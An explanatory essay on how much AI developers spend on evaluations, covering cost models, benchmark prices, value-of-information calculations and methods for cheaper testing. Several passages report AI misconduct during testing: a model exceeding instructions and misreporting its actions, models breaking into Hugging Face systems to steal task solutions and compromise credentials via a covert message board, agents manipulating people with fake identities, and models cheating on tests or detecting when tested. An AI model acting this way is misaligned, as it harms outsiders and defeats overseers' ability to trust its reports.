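# How to get AI developers to spend enough on evaluations

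## The question and the trade-off behind it

An evaluation of an AI system is a planned test of what the system can do, or tends to do, run to inform a decision about it. Some evaluations use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so that people can compare systems. Others are less structured. For example, a specialist might spend a week trying to make a chatbot give dangerous advice, or a company might let a few customers use a new version and watch what happens. All evaluations take money, staff time and computing power, and the developer (the company or team that builds the system) usually decides how much to spend. Whether developers spend enough, and what would make them spend more, are open questions in AI policy.

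In an ordinary case, a company uses a language model to answer customers' questions about orders and refunds. When someone rewrites the model's instructions, the company wants to know whether the answers have got worse before it puts the new version into use. *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing business systems, recommends starting with checks that ordinary software can do, such as whether a reply has the required format, and only then paying for a second language model to grade the content. The software checks run after every change, while the more expensive grading runs less often unless an incident makes it necessary. According to the guide, repairing errors found after launch costs far more than the testing would have. If that were true everywhere and companies knew it, nobody would need to motivate them to test.

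In September 2026, OpenAI scrapped the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra after researchers raised concerns during internal safety tests, as CNA reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). The tests indicated that the model could go beyond a user's instructions and then not accurately report what it had done, according to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026).

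A developer can respond to a bad result by withholding the release or by making the model safer. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company deploys a model whose remaining risks exceed the acceptable level only after adding safeguards that bring them down. A developer can also restrict who works with a system and how. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI moved work on Astra and its other cyber models into isolated environments with limited network access. OpenAI did this because of preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability, and because of a separate security incident in which, OpenAI says, Astra played no part.

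At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group advises on whether a model's risks are acceptable, and in Europe the board of the company's Irish subsidiary oversees the process. Outside experts may contribute, but mostly the same company chooses the tests, pays for them, reads the results and has to give up the launch if the results are bad.

### Choosing an evaluation

Gupta, Hullman and Subramonyam (2024), in *A Conceptual Framework for Ethical Evaluation of Machine Learning Systems*, describe the choice of a test in the language of decision theory. A team faces a set of possible evaluations, $A = \{a_1, a_2, \ldots\}$. Each option is a plan that settles the method, the metrics and the sample of cases or people. The team assigns every option a utility and picks the option with the highest:

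$$u(a) = \mathbb{E}[IG(a)] - \mathbb{E}[EH(a)] - \mathbb{E}[cost(a)]$$

$IG$ is information gain, which is what the team learns about the difference between the system's intended and actual behavior. That includes how well the system handles new cases, whether it keeps working on strange or hostile inputs, and how often it is likely to hurt someone once in use.

$EH$ is ethical harm, which here mainly means harm that the test itself causes. For example, for one week in January 2012, Facebook changed the ranking of posts for more than 600,000 people who did not know they were in an experiment. Workers who probe a chatbot for vile output also have to read it. Gupta and colleagues write this term as a weighted sum over values such as privacy and fairness, $\sum_j w_j\,\mathbb{E}[EH_j(a)]$, where the weights can reflect a team's priorities or a regulator's demands.

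The last term covers material resources: labelled data, labour, time, money.

Some made-up numbers show how the formula works. The company with the customer-service model is considering a quick automated check and a two-week trial on real customers. It expects the check's findings to be worth \$30,000 in avoided mistakes. The check costs \$5,000 and harms nobody, so its net value is \$25,000. The company expects the trial's findings to be worth \$60,000, but the trial costs \$40,000 and the company values the harm to customers who get wrong answers about their refunds at \$10,000, so the trial's net value is \$10,000. Since running no test has a net value of zero, the company runs the check, even though it would learn more from the trial.

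The example gives the information a dollar value without showing how to work it out, which is hard. Learning about a system reduces uncertainty, but this is worth money only if it improves a decision. Economists call that expected improvement the value of information. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the first term should ideally be the benefit of the best action the team could take after seeing the result, compared with taking no action, but they add that this is even harder to estimate.

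The $\mathbb{E}$ in front of each term stands for an expectation, an average over possible outcomes. All three terms are forecasts because the team has to choose a test before running it. The team would have no reason to run a test if it already knew the result. The harm depends partly on how the system treats the people in the test, which is one of the things the team is trying to find out. The bill is also uncertain until the work is done.

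Microsoft got such a forecast badly wrong in 2016 with Tay, a chatbot. After offline user studies and stress tests, the company concluded that Tay was ready for the public and put it on Twitter for live testing and release. Microsoft had to take it down within 24 hours because users had exploited a weakness that made it post offensive material. The team had learned less from the offline tests than it believed, and the live test did more harm than it expected. Forecasting is harder still for a team that has never tested its system, because it has no earlier results to work from. Gupta and colleagues suggest that such a team look at similar models first, then choose each later test based on the results of earlier ones.

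They give no method for measuring any of the three terms, and say they aim "to prompt reflection" on what choosing the best evaluation would involve. Nobody seems to have supplied a method since. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, look at the same trade-off from the side of European regulators, who must not impose a burden that clearly outweighs its benefit. Mougan and colleagues divide the burden into the cost of developing a test, the cost of running it, and how far it intrudes on the developer's business. They offer criteria for the information, such as whether a test is realistic and whether it can detect meaningful changes in performance, but no common measure. Weighing the information against the burden remains, in their words, "an open challenge". The formula can still help two people who disagree about whether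 to run a test find out whether they disagree about what it would reveal, whom it would hurt or what it would cost.

### When cost counts against testing

Gupta and colleagues list insufficient resources as the fifth of six difficulties with applying their formula. Their example is Tesla, which tested its Autopilot driving system on public roads in California, where the system was involved in fatal crashes. Live roads supply rare events that a simulation can miss, such as odd weather or an erratic driver. Critics still want companies to do more offline testing first, such as checking whether the car recognises pedestrians, but doing both would cost considerably more. Makers of ordinary cars pay for expensive crash tests, partly because American courts began in the late 1960s to hold them liable for injuries that a car's design made worse.

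The discussion ends with the open question of how to motivate practitioners "to devote sufficient resources to evaluations" when they must weigh an evaluation's cost against the value of the information it provides. According to the paper, teams may run fewer evaluations than regulators would prefer because utility falls as cost rises.

A regulator who cared only about the public would also subtract the cost of testing, because staff and computing power have other uses, and under a rule that ignored cost, developers would never stop testing. So subtracting the cost does not by itself lead to too little testing. In the example above, the company is right to skip the customer trial if the findings are worth \$60,000 to the company and nothing to anyone else.

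If other companies use the same model and the first company shared its results, these companies and their customers would gain another \$35,000 from the trial but only \$5,000 from the quick check. In total, the trial is worth \$45,000 and the check \$30,000. Even though its calculations are correct, the first company still picks the check, which is worse for the public.

### Three reasons for too little testing

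A developer may test too little because some of the benefit goes to other people, because it can't pay for more tests, or because it misjudges what it would learn from them. The formula looks much the same in each case, but the remedies differ.

First, a developer may be unable to pay. Suppose the trial's findings are worth \$80,000 to the company, and the company knows it, but has only \$20,000 to spend. It cannot run the trial. Gupta and colleagues allow for this in an alternative version of their framework, where the team chooses only among evaluations that fit within a maximum budget. Something like this happens in practice. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with ten people from organisations that build models, and one, from a non-profit, mentioned a lack of research staff to do such evaluations. Cheaper tests, shared tools or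 someone else's money would help a developer in this position, while a fine would mostly leave it with less to spend.

Misjudgement is different, because the developer loses by its own standards. If the trial is worth \$80,000 to the company and the team guesses \$60,000, the team gives up an option worth \$30,000 for one worth \$25,000, and probably never finds out. Gupta and colleagues also point out that when a team does too little testing in the field where people will use a model, the results may look good enough, but the model may then fail badly in use. They cite an analysis of 130 medical AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration, 93 of which had no assessment at more than one site. A team can also err the other way, by overstating the distant benefits of a test to excuse the harm the test does now. Better methods and outside review are the natural remedies, since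 extra money is unlikely to change much for a team that believes it has already tested enough.

The remaining reason, that the value goes to others, is the hardest to deal with, because a developer that has the money and judges correctly may still not run the test. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) lists customers, regulators, funders and the media among the others who use the results, and notes that customers rely on published scores because they cannot assess abilities directly. According to *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), the field's unanswered questions include how much of a test's value its maker can keep, how much one additional difficult test question is worth to society, and how that value compares with what the people who write such questions earn.

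Academic research already showed a mismatch between those who run tests and those who rely on them before the current generation of models. *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) covers 200 papers published between 2017 and 2021 at leading conferences on language processing and computer vision. Of these, 195 evaluated a model, 175 using test data from the same distribution as the training data and 53 using data from elsewhere (some did both). Only 31 reported whether differences were statistically significant, 26 gave error bars, and none analysed fairness.

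For the researchers' own purpose this made some sense. They mostly wanted to know whether one learning method beat another, which Hutchinson and colleagues call a learner-centric evaluation. Someone deciding whether to use a model in a hospital or a car needs an application-centric one, which predicts what will happen when the model meets the people and equipment around it. To treat a test-set accuracy score as an answer to that second question, a reader has to accept six assumptions, and between them these leave eight gaps:

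| Assumption | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| Only direct consequences matter | How the developer obtained the data and treated the workers; legal and social duties |
| Inputs and correct answers capture the setting | Feedback between the model and its surroundings; cases where the "correct" answer depends on culture or interpretation |
| Inputs stop mattering once the model has made its prediction | Separate results for different groups or dangerous situations |
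| One number can sum up all effects | Harms and benefits that have no common scale |
| All errors are equally bad | Errors that do far more damage than others |
| Test data resemble the data in real use | Changes in the data over time |

Two vision systems can have the same accuracy even if one misses a pedestrian on the pavement and the other misses a pedestrian crossing the road. The car maker needs to know which one it has bought, and accuracy alone can't show this. The researchers would not have closed these gaps by spending a larger budget on more tests of the same kind.

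Reuel and colleagues found a similar pattern among developers. They scored 186 reports that developers issued with their models on how well they covered evaluations of subjects such as bias, privacy and environmental cost, from 0 (no evaluation reported) to 3 (enough detail to understand the evaluation). The developers' reports averaged 0.77, while studies by outside evaluators averaged 2.64. The comparison probably favors the outside evaluators, because the researchers found those studies by searching for evaluations on these subjects. The scores also measure only what developers published, so a company that ran evaluations but didn't report them would score 0.

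Developers' reporting on environmental cost fell significantly after the third quarter of 2023, although several companies had earlier shown that they could do it, so a lack of money or methods doesn't explain the drop very well. One interviewee from a for-profit developer said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". For a developer like that, the remedy has to change what it gains or loses by testing, through liability, legal requirements or rewards, or else someone who benefits from the test has to pay for it. People in the same interviews also complained about a lack of staff and methods, so a single developer may well need more than one remedy.

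## What an evaluation costs

The quick check would cost the customer-service company \$5,000 and the trial \$40,000. Sums like these include building the test, running the system through it and grading the output. Human experts often have to attempt the same tasks too, because the system's score means little without theirs for comparison. Waiting for the result may also delay the launch. The test itself may do damage, which Gupta and colleagues count separately in their formula as ethical harm.

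Building a test is a one-off expense, while running and grading cost money again with every new system. Write $B$ for the cost of building, including any human comparison, $r$ and $g$ for the cost of running and grading one pass through the test, $k$ for the number of passes each system makes, and $n$ for the number of systems that take the test before it goes out of date. The average cost per system is then

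$$\frac{B}{n} + k(r + g)$$

with delay and harm on top. The figures that evaluators publish mostly cover $r$ and $g$, for a single pass.

### Running and grading

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, published a long list of such prices in the article *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). Many of the prices are for testing agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code editor. Testing nine models on nine benchmarks for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of agents, cost about \$40,000. That paid for 21,730 rollouts, which are complete attempts by an agent at one task, at about \$1.84 each. An independent reproduction cost \$46,000.

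Costs vary widely around the average. On GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants, one pass cost anywhere from \$7.80 to \$2,829. This is partly because developers charge very different prices. Claude Opus 4.1 cost \$15 per million input tokens (short pieces of text), while Gemini 2.0 Flash cost \$0.10. Cost also depends on the software that gives the model tools and feeds back the results. One comparison of agent set-ups found a 33-fold difference in cost on identical tasks.

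Spending more on an evaluation run does not reliably produce a better score. On a benchmark of web tasks, one agent got 40% right for \$1,577 and another got 42% right for \$171.

Grading can also be a large expense. In PaperBench, an agent has to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, and a second model then marks the work against 8,316 criteria. With OpenAI's o1 as the agent, the model use costs about \$400 per paper, or \$8,000 in all. Marking with a small model adds \$1,320, and renting processors brings the total to about \$9,500. Marking with o1 instead would cost about \$830 per paper, or \$16,600, which is about twice the cost of running the agent. These prices are for a 2024 model, so the proportions are a better guide to today's costs than the dollar amounts.

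*EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives more recent figures, taken from a public leaderboard in June 2026, for the measured costs of five software and assistant benchmarks. One pass through all five cost about \$5,700 with Claude 5, \$3,100 with GPT-5.5 and \$2,700 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini was the cheapest overall but cost the most on the 500 software problems of SWE-bench Verified.

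| Benchmark | What one pass involves | Cost of one pass |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 7 research-engineering tasks, up to 8 hours each (processors only) | \$140–840 |
| SWE-bench Verified, June 2026 | 500 software problems | \$715–935 |
| GAIA, June 2026 | 165 tasks for a general assistant | \$122–1,305 |
| The Well | 80 training runs of a model for scientific simulation | about \$2,400 |
| MLE-Bench | 75 machine-learning competitions, 24 hours each | about \$5,500 |
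| PaperBench | 20 papers to reproduce | about \$9,500 |

The two rows dated June 2026 are from Shi and colleagues and the others from the Hugging Face article.

None of these sums looks large for a company, but a developer rarely pays them only once. A team tuning an agent retests it after each change to the instructions, the surrounding software or the model. Running SWE-bench Verified thirty times at \$760 a run costs \$22,800, and the team also has to test whatever it is comparing its agent with.

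A single run also leaves a lot to chance. On τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, performance can drop from 60% on one run to 25% when the agent has to succeed in all eight runs. A company whose agent handles refunds would want to know the second number. Running every combination of model and benchmark on the agent leaderboard eight times would raise its bill from \$40,000 to about \$320,000, and eight runs of PaperBench would cost about \$76,000 for one agent. The number of runs worth paying for depends on the decision the evaluation will inform. The leaderboard's operators have paused testing of new models to work on reliability.

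### Building the test and finding people to compare with

The cost of building a test is harder to find than the cost of running one, and for dangerous abilities it can be many times higher. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, described an example in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, published in July 2026. A client had asked for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark that would require models to find and exploit serious software flaws not yet made public. To do this responsibly, Canal said, EquiStamp would have to buy information about such flaws on the market where hackers sell it. One flaw can cost \$50,000 to \$100,000, and the other bidders include the governments of Russia and North Korea.

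A test with 20 flaws at \$75,000 each would cost \$1.5 million before any model had taken it. If 50 systems take the test, that comes to \$30,000 per system. If the test is useful for only five, it comes to \$300,000 per system, and the cost of running the test is small by comparison. Both outcomes are possible. Axios reports that existing cyber benchmarks have become too easy for many frontier models (the most capable ones at a given time), which all score highly on them, and that Cisco built a new internal benchmark because it had no better way to measure its own security models. A test made of secret flaws could also expire early, because a flaw stops being useful as a test item once its details are public.

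According to Canal, one frontier developer dismissed his concern and said its model could simply look for new flaws on the open internet. That would save the developer the \$1.5 million by moving the cost to whoever owns the software.

Spending heavily to build a benchmark can also make later tests cheaper. NAS-Bench-101, a benchmark for methods that search for good neural-network designs, used more than 100 years of processor time to train a large set of designs in advance and put the results in a table. Anyone comparing two search methods can now look up results that would otherwise take from one to more than 100 processor-hours per run.

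Checking that a test works is part of building it, and a maker who skimps on this passes the cost on to the test's users. According to the Hugging Face article, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in the original version of τ-bench. On two of the leaderboard's other benchmarks, faults in the test environment affected around 40% of runs, so anyone who paid for those runs learned less than the number of runs suggests.

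Comparing AI systems with human experts can cost far more than the computing. RE-Bench, made by METR, a non-profit that assesses the risks of AI systems, includes 71 attempts by human experts at tasks with an eight-hour limit. At \$150 an hour, a rate METR has used elsewhere, 71 full attempts would cost about \$85,000. One pass by an AI agent uses at most \$840 of processor time. The human attempts are a one-off cost, so the cost per system falls as more systems take the test, as long as the tasks stay hard enough for the comparison to be useful.

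Evaluators sometimes estimate what human work on a task would cost without paying anyone to do it. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR did this for a public project in which volunteers compete to train a language model as fast as possible. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and separately had an AI model estimate the work behind each improvement. Both methods gave roughly 16 hours per one-percent speedup, or about \$2,500 at \$150 an hour. The estimate was cheap to make, but METR stresses that it is very uncertain.

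### Delay, and harm during the test

A finished system earns nothing while it waits for a test result. If the customer-service company expects its new version to save \$15,000 a week, holding it back for two weeks costs \$30,000 on top of the bill for the test. For a large developer, delay can cost more than everything else. If a new model would earn \$20 million a week, a one-week delay costs as much as running the whole agent leaderboard more than 480 times.

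Delaying a launch for testing has a cost even when the result is good. The sales OpenAI lost when it gave up the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of what the tests had found are a cost of that decision, not of the testing. But a developer choosing how thoroughly to test may well consider both costs, since a longer test delays the launch and is also more likely to turn up a reason to cancel it.

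Safety testing usually does little harm, but in July 2026 it did a great deal. During testing, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems without any person directing them. They took roughly 17,600 actions over two and a half days to steal the solutions to the tasks they were supposed to solve, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. They also compromised login credentials on four other platforms. OpenAI didn't discover that its own models were responsible until at least a week after the first problematic behavior, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

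*AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes another such case. During cybersecurity testing at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, agents created fake human identities and used them to manipulate people. Both tests were meant to reveal dangerous behavior, but they also exposed outsiders to it. A forecast that counted only harm to the testers and their equipment would have been far too low.

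Finding out what happened also costs money. According to METR's account of the inquiry, reposted in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices over a total of six days. They concentrated on about a week of activity, during which the agents had coordinated the attack through an unauthorised message board.

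By METR's figures, the inquiry used about \$400,000 worth of AI models in those six days. Three people working eight-hour days at \$150 an hour would have cost about \$22,000 over the same period, so nearly all of the expense was computing. METR estimates that a rigorous two-month inquiry would cost \$10 million or more. Two months at the six-day inquiry's daily rate would cost about \$4 million, so the higher estimate implies a more intensive inquiry as well as a longer one.

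### Who runs out of money and who runs out of time

The Hugging Face article puts the cost of training a frontier model at \$50 million to \$100 million. Eight passes through PaperBench would add about 0.1% to that, and the \$320,000 version of the agent leaderboard, which covers nine models, would add 0.3% to 0.6%. These shares are smaller if a developer spends more on training. A developer also pays less than these prices to test its own model, because it pays for the computing rather than the price it charges customers. Only something on the scale of METR's two-month inquiry, at 10% to 20% of the training cost, would be a noticeable part of the budget. A company that trains frontier models is therefore unlikely to skip a standard benchmark because it can't afford it.

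For small developers, evaluating a model can cost more than training it. The Well is a collection of 16 scientific datasets for models that simulate things like fluids and supernova explosions. Training one such model takes 12 hours on a single processor and costs about \$30. A full evaluation requires 80 of these training runs (five settings on each of the 16 datasets) and costs about \$2,400.

Researchers study how a model changes during training by testing saved versions of it. The Pythia project released 154 saved versions of each of its 16 language models, 2,464 in all. Testing every version can cost more than training the models did.

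University researchers who want to check a frontier model have to pay for the test from a research grant rather than a training budget. One pass through GAIA can cost more than a graduate student's annual travel allowance. Comparing six models on PaperBench, with three passes each, would cost more than \$150,000. OpenAI released a cheaper version of PaperBench, at about \$4,200 per pass, because many groups could not afford the full one. The cheaper version costs less because it skips running the agent's code, so it cannot show whether the agent reproduced the paper's results.

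METR, one of the best-funded outside evaluators (organisations that test systems they did not build), raised commitments of around \$71 million in six months of 2026, according to its *Updates*. A \$10 million inquiry would take about a seventh of that, which is a lot for one incident but possible. METR also gets some of its computing from the companies it studies. It says that developers including OpenAI and Anthropic have provided it with access and tokens.

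These evaluators often lack time with the model. Some testers told Axios that they now get far less time before a release than they used to, in some cases days instead of weeks. They often share a single connection to the model with other testers, and it accepts only a limited number of requests. Evaluators can't solve this with money. Suppose an evaluator wanted to repeat the leaderboard's 21,730 rollouts, and each took 20 minutes. If the connection allowed ten rollouts at once, the job would take 30 days. If it allowed 100, the job would take three days.

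METR (2026) had access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 for 10 business days to evaluate it. METR ran only a few tests itself and based its assessment mainly on what it already knew about earlier models and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. This was a reasonable use of ten days, but the outside assessment therefore depended largely on evaluations that Anthropic had chosen and paid for.

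The work is also getting slower. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that models cheat more on tests and increasingly recognise when they are in a test, so testers have to work out how a model would behave if it did not know it was being tested. METR's capability update for late 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes these capabilities in its title as "getting harder to measure". Chan attributes the short testing windows, the restricted access and even the expensive benchmarks to testers' need to stay on good terms with companies, which give access voluntarily.

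Testing earlier would ease some of the pressure. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside evaluators, who until recently often saw only the final version of a model shortly before release, need access similar to an employee's during development. Apollo is an outside evaluator and would get that access, so it has an interest in the proposal. Its factual point is still strong: the Hugging Face incident arose long before there was a final version to test. Tests run during training also need not delay the launch. They do have to be repeated as the model changes, which takes more computing, but frontier developers can spare computing more easily than time.

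### Making evaluations cheaper

The biggest savings come from asking fewer questions. In a static benchmark, where the model answers each question once and uses no tools, many questions carry nearly the same information. Researchers can use earlier models' answers to estimate how hard each question is and how well it separates strong models from weak ones, then keep a small set that predicts the full score. One team cut MMLU, a benchmark of about 14,000 questions on academic subjects, to 100 questions that predicted the full score with an error of about 2%.

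Another approach is to test every model cheaply, then spend more only on the leading ones. On HELM, a large benchmark from 2022, this kind of approach cut the computing by a factor of 100 to 200 and left the ranking almost unchanged. Testing 30 models on the full HELM had cost roughly \$100,000 in fees and computing, so nearly the same ranking could have cost \$500 to \$1,000.

Agent benchmarks have fewer tasks, each task is a long piece of work, and the outcome varies from run to run. The best method in the Hugging Face article keeps only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of past attempts solved, because a task that nearly every agent passes or fails does little to distinguish them. If agents pass a task with probability $p$, the variance of the result is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when $p$ is one half, 0.21 at either end of the chosen range, and less than 0.05 when $p$ is 5% or 95%. Dropping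 the tasks outside this range cuts costs by a factor of 2 to 3.5 while preserving the ranking, which would bring the \$320,000 leaderboard down to between \$91,000 and \$160,000. No general method of this kind exists for benchmarks like The Well, where the test consists of training models.

All these methods are designed to preserve a ranking, but safety testers often want to know whether a model can do something at all. If no earlier model could complete a kind of cyberattack, the filter would remove that task, even though a new model's first success on it might be the most important result of the evaluation. The reduced test is much less risky for a developer choosing between two versions of a customer-service agent.

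Evaluators can also stop a run before the agent has finished. In one example from Shi and colleagues, an agent took 45 steps to fix a bug, but it made the decisive change at step 23 and spent the rest of the run checking it. Their system, EarlyEval, learns from records of other agents' runs on the same benchmark. After every step, one small statistical model estimates how likely the run is to succeed and another estimates how likely it is to fail, using signs such as repeated edits that produce the same error. When either estimate passes a threshold, the system ends the run and records the predicted result.

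Across three benchmarks, the method removed 13% to 26% of the steps, and 89% to 97% of its predictions were right. On SWE-bench Verified, it used 33% fewer input tokens and 29% fewer output tokens, which would cut the cost of a \$760 pass by about \$230. It changed each agent's score by 1.1 percentage points on average. The method needs records from many earlier agents, so it can't help with a new benchmark. Even when it correctly predicts that an agent will fix the fault, nobody sees what the agent would have done in the remaining steps, which could matter in a test of misbehavior.

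Tests that are cheap to run may also be cheap to build. *EvalResearchBench* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave nine AI agents three hours each to design a test that would reproduce the results of 14 established benchmarks. Each agent had \$100 for its own work and \$100 for trying out the test. Running the finished test on 13 models could cost at most \$120. The best test put about 75% of pairs of models in the same order as the established benchmarks. Guessing would get 50%, and the established benchmarks' rankings differ enough that no test could exceed 91%.

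A simple sample of 120 public tasks, with the number from each source fixed by people, scored about 68%. The test with the lowest recorded running cost ordered the models best, so spending more did not produce a better test in this experiment. Some of the AI-built tests cut off answers or let a few questions dominate the score, and one ran out of money before it had covered all the models. An evaluation that puts one pair in four in the wrong order might be good enough for deciding which of 20 ideas to try next, but a company would be unwise to base a release on it.

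The remaining way to save money is to avoid paying for the same test several times. A developer, a university group, an auditor and a journalist may each run some of the same models on some of the same benchmarks, and most publish only a final score. If the first shared the full record of every run, the others could study reliability or look for faults without repeating the tests. The EvalEval Coalition has a common format for such records, called Every Eval Ever, with tools that convert the output of popular testing software into it.

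Using an expensive result twice halves the cost per user. That is about what the filter for agent tasks saves at the low end, and far less than the savings on static benchmarks. The Hugging Face article nevertheless claims, without giving a calculation, that using results twice would save more than all the methods for shortening tests combined. Sharing results does work for tests like The Well, which nothing else makes much cheaper. It also helps the other methods, since both the filter and EarlyEval depend on records of past runs. But someone who doubts a developer's result has to run at least part of the test again, and published records can leak answers into the training of later models.

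Used together, the filter might cut the cost of the \$320,000 leaderboard to \$160,000, early stopping might cut it further to about \$120,000, and sharing the result between two users might bring it down to \$60,000 each. The real cost would probably be higher, because the filter keeps tasks whose outcome is uncertain, and early stopping is likely to save least on those.

### Testing early or testing cheaply

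Waiting also makes an evaluation cheaper. In the short talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Cottier says that the price of any given level of performance falls quickly, by a factor of between nine and 900 a year in his data. But finding out what the newest models can do at their best is expensive, he says, because many recent models do better on hard tasks when the user pays for them to reason for longer. He estimates that thorough and timely measurement could cost millions of dollars a year.

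*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) estimates a slower decline, of about 5 to 10 times a year between April 2024 and November 2025. It is probably the better guide to testing costs, because it covers far more models and measures the cost of completing a whole benchmark, which reflects the greater number of tokens newer models use to reach an answer. It also finds that running frontier models gets 3 to 18 times more expensive each year. OpenAI, for example, spent about \$3,000 per task when it tested its o3 model at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark. Overall, the cost of running the benchmarks in the paper's data stayed flat or rose.

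If prices keep falling five- to tenfold a year, a measurement that costs \$3 million today would cost \$300,000 to \$600,000 in a year and \$30,000 to \$120,000 in two. A developer that cared only about the price of the test would wait. But the price of using the capability also falls, including for people who want to misuse it. If a model can break into a company's network today at a cost of \$3,000 per attempt, few criminals will bother with small targets. After two or three years of the same decline, an attempt would cost about \$30. Paying for the expensive test now would give software makers and the police those years to prepare before attacks become affordable. They would lose that time if the developer waited for the test to become cheap.

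## What the information from an evaluation is worth

An early warning that models can break into company networks is worth paying for only if someone acts on it, such as by fixing the software before attacks become cheap. The same is true of a developer's own tests. The customer-service company valued its trial's findings at \$60,000 because it expected to use them to avoid mistakes that would cost that much. If it had planned to launch the new version regardless of the results, the findings would have been worth nothing for that decision, even though the company would have learned just as much.

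### Information gain and value of information

Information gain, the reduction in uncertainty, can be measured in bits, a standard unit. Seeing how a fair coin landed gives one bit. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of preferring British spelling and a 5% chance of having a serious security flaw. A test that settles the spelling question gives one bit, while one that settles the security question gives only about 0.29 bits, because the developer was already fairly sure there was no flaw. A team that ranked tests by information gain would therefore run the spelling test first.

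In "Information Value Theory" (1966), Ronald Howard argued that information theory can't show how much an uncertainty matters, because it considers only probabilities and not consequences. In his example, a company bids for a contract without knowing what the work will cost or how low its rivals will bid. With Howard's numbers, learning the lowest rival bid is worth 27 times as much as learning the cost of the work. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer had already shown, in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), how to value an experiment before running it, by averaging over the results it might produce.

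*The Value of Information in War* gives a simple case, in which someone faces a 10% chance of heavy rain that would ruin a \$500 suit. Without an umbrella, the expected loss is \$50. Suppose an umbrella costs \$20. With no forecast, the person should buy one. With a perfect forecast, the person would buy one only if rain was coming, at an average cost of \$2, so the forecast is worth \$18. If a friend had already lent the person an umbrella, the weather would be just as uncertain, but the forecast would be worth nothing because the person would carry the umbrella either way.

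In general, the value of information is

$$VOI = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_t\, \mathbb{E}[U(t)\mid x]\Big] - \max_t\, \mathbb{E}[U(t)]$$

where $x$ is the test result, $t$ is an action and $U(t)$ is the payoff from that action. The last term is the expected payoff of the best action without a test. To calculate the first term, take each possible result, find the best action given that result, and average the payoffs according to how likely each result is. If the same action is best after every result, the two terms are equal and the test is worth nothing for this decision. The value can't be negative if the decision-maker knows how reliable the test is, because it is always possible to ignore the result. The cost of the test is a separate subtraction.

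### A worked example

In an invented example, a developer has finished a model that has a 5% chance of a serious flaw. Releasing the model earns \$20 million, but if the flaw is there, it will cause \$500 million of harm. The developer bears 20% of that harm, or \$100 million, through things like compensation and lost customers. The developer can also harden the model first, which removes any flaw but reduces the earnings to \$12 million. The example counts only the developer's own gains and losses.

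Without a test, the developer compares two expected payoffs, in millions of dollars:

$$\text{release: } 20 - 0.05 \times 100 = 15 \qquad \text{harden: } 12$$

It releases the model and expects to make \$15 million.

A perfect test would always show whether the flaw was there. In the 5% of cases with a flaw, the developer would harden the model and make \$12 million. In the other 95%, it would release the model as it is and make \$20 million.

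$$0.05 \times 12 + 0.95 \times 20 = 19.6 \qquad 19.6 - 15 = 4.6$$

The perfect test is worth \$4.6 million to the developer. Decision theorists call this the expected value of perfect information, and no test for this flaw could be worth more. The developer can therefore refuse a \$5 million test without asking how accurate it is.

Real tests make mistakes. Suppose a test raises an alarm for 80% of flawed models and for 10% of sound ones. The overall chance of an alarm is $0.05 \times 0.8 + 0.95 \times 0.1 = 0.135$. Most alarms are false, because sound models are so much more common. After an alarm, the chance of a flaw is

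$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.8}{0.135} \approx 0.296$$

If there is an alarm, releasing the model has an expected payoff of $20 - 0.296 \times 100$, a loss of about \$9.6 million, so the developer hardens it and makes \$12 million. If there is no alarm, the chance of a flaw falls to $0.01/0.865$, or about 1.2%, and the developer releases the model with an expected payoff of about \$18.8 million. The table shows all four cases.

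| Flaw | Alarm | Probability | Payoff without the test | Payoff with the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 4% | –\$80 million | \$12 million |
| Yes | No | 1% | –\$80 million | –\$80 million |
| No | Yes | 9.5% | \$20 million | \$12 million |
| No | No | 85.5% | \$20 million | \$20 million |
| Average | | | \$15 million | \$17.92 million |

The test is worth \$2.92 million. It changes the payoff only when it raises an alarm. In 4% of cases, the alarm catches a flaw and saves the developer \$92 million, which adds \$3.68 million on average. In another 9.5%, the alarm is false and the developer spends \$8 million on hardening a sound model, which subtracts \$0.76 million on average.

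The developer still has to subtract each test's cost from its value. If the perfect test costs \$3 million and the imperfect one \$500,000, their net values are \$1.6 million and \$2.42 million, so the developer should buy the imperfect test.

### When a result changes nothing

The developer is indifferent between releasing and hardening when the chance of a flaw is 8%, because the expected loss from releasing is then \$8 million, the same as the cost of hardening. A test is worth something only if at least one of its results can move the developer's estimate across 8%.

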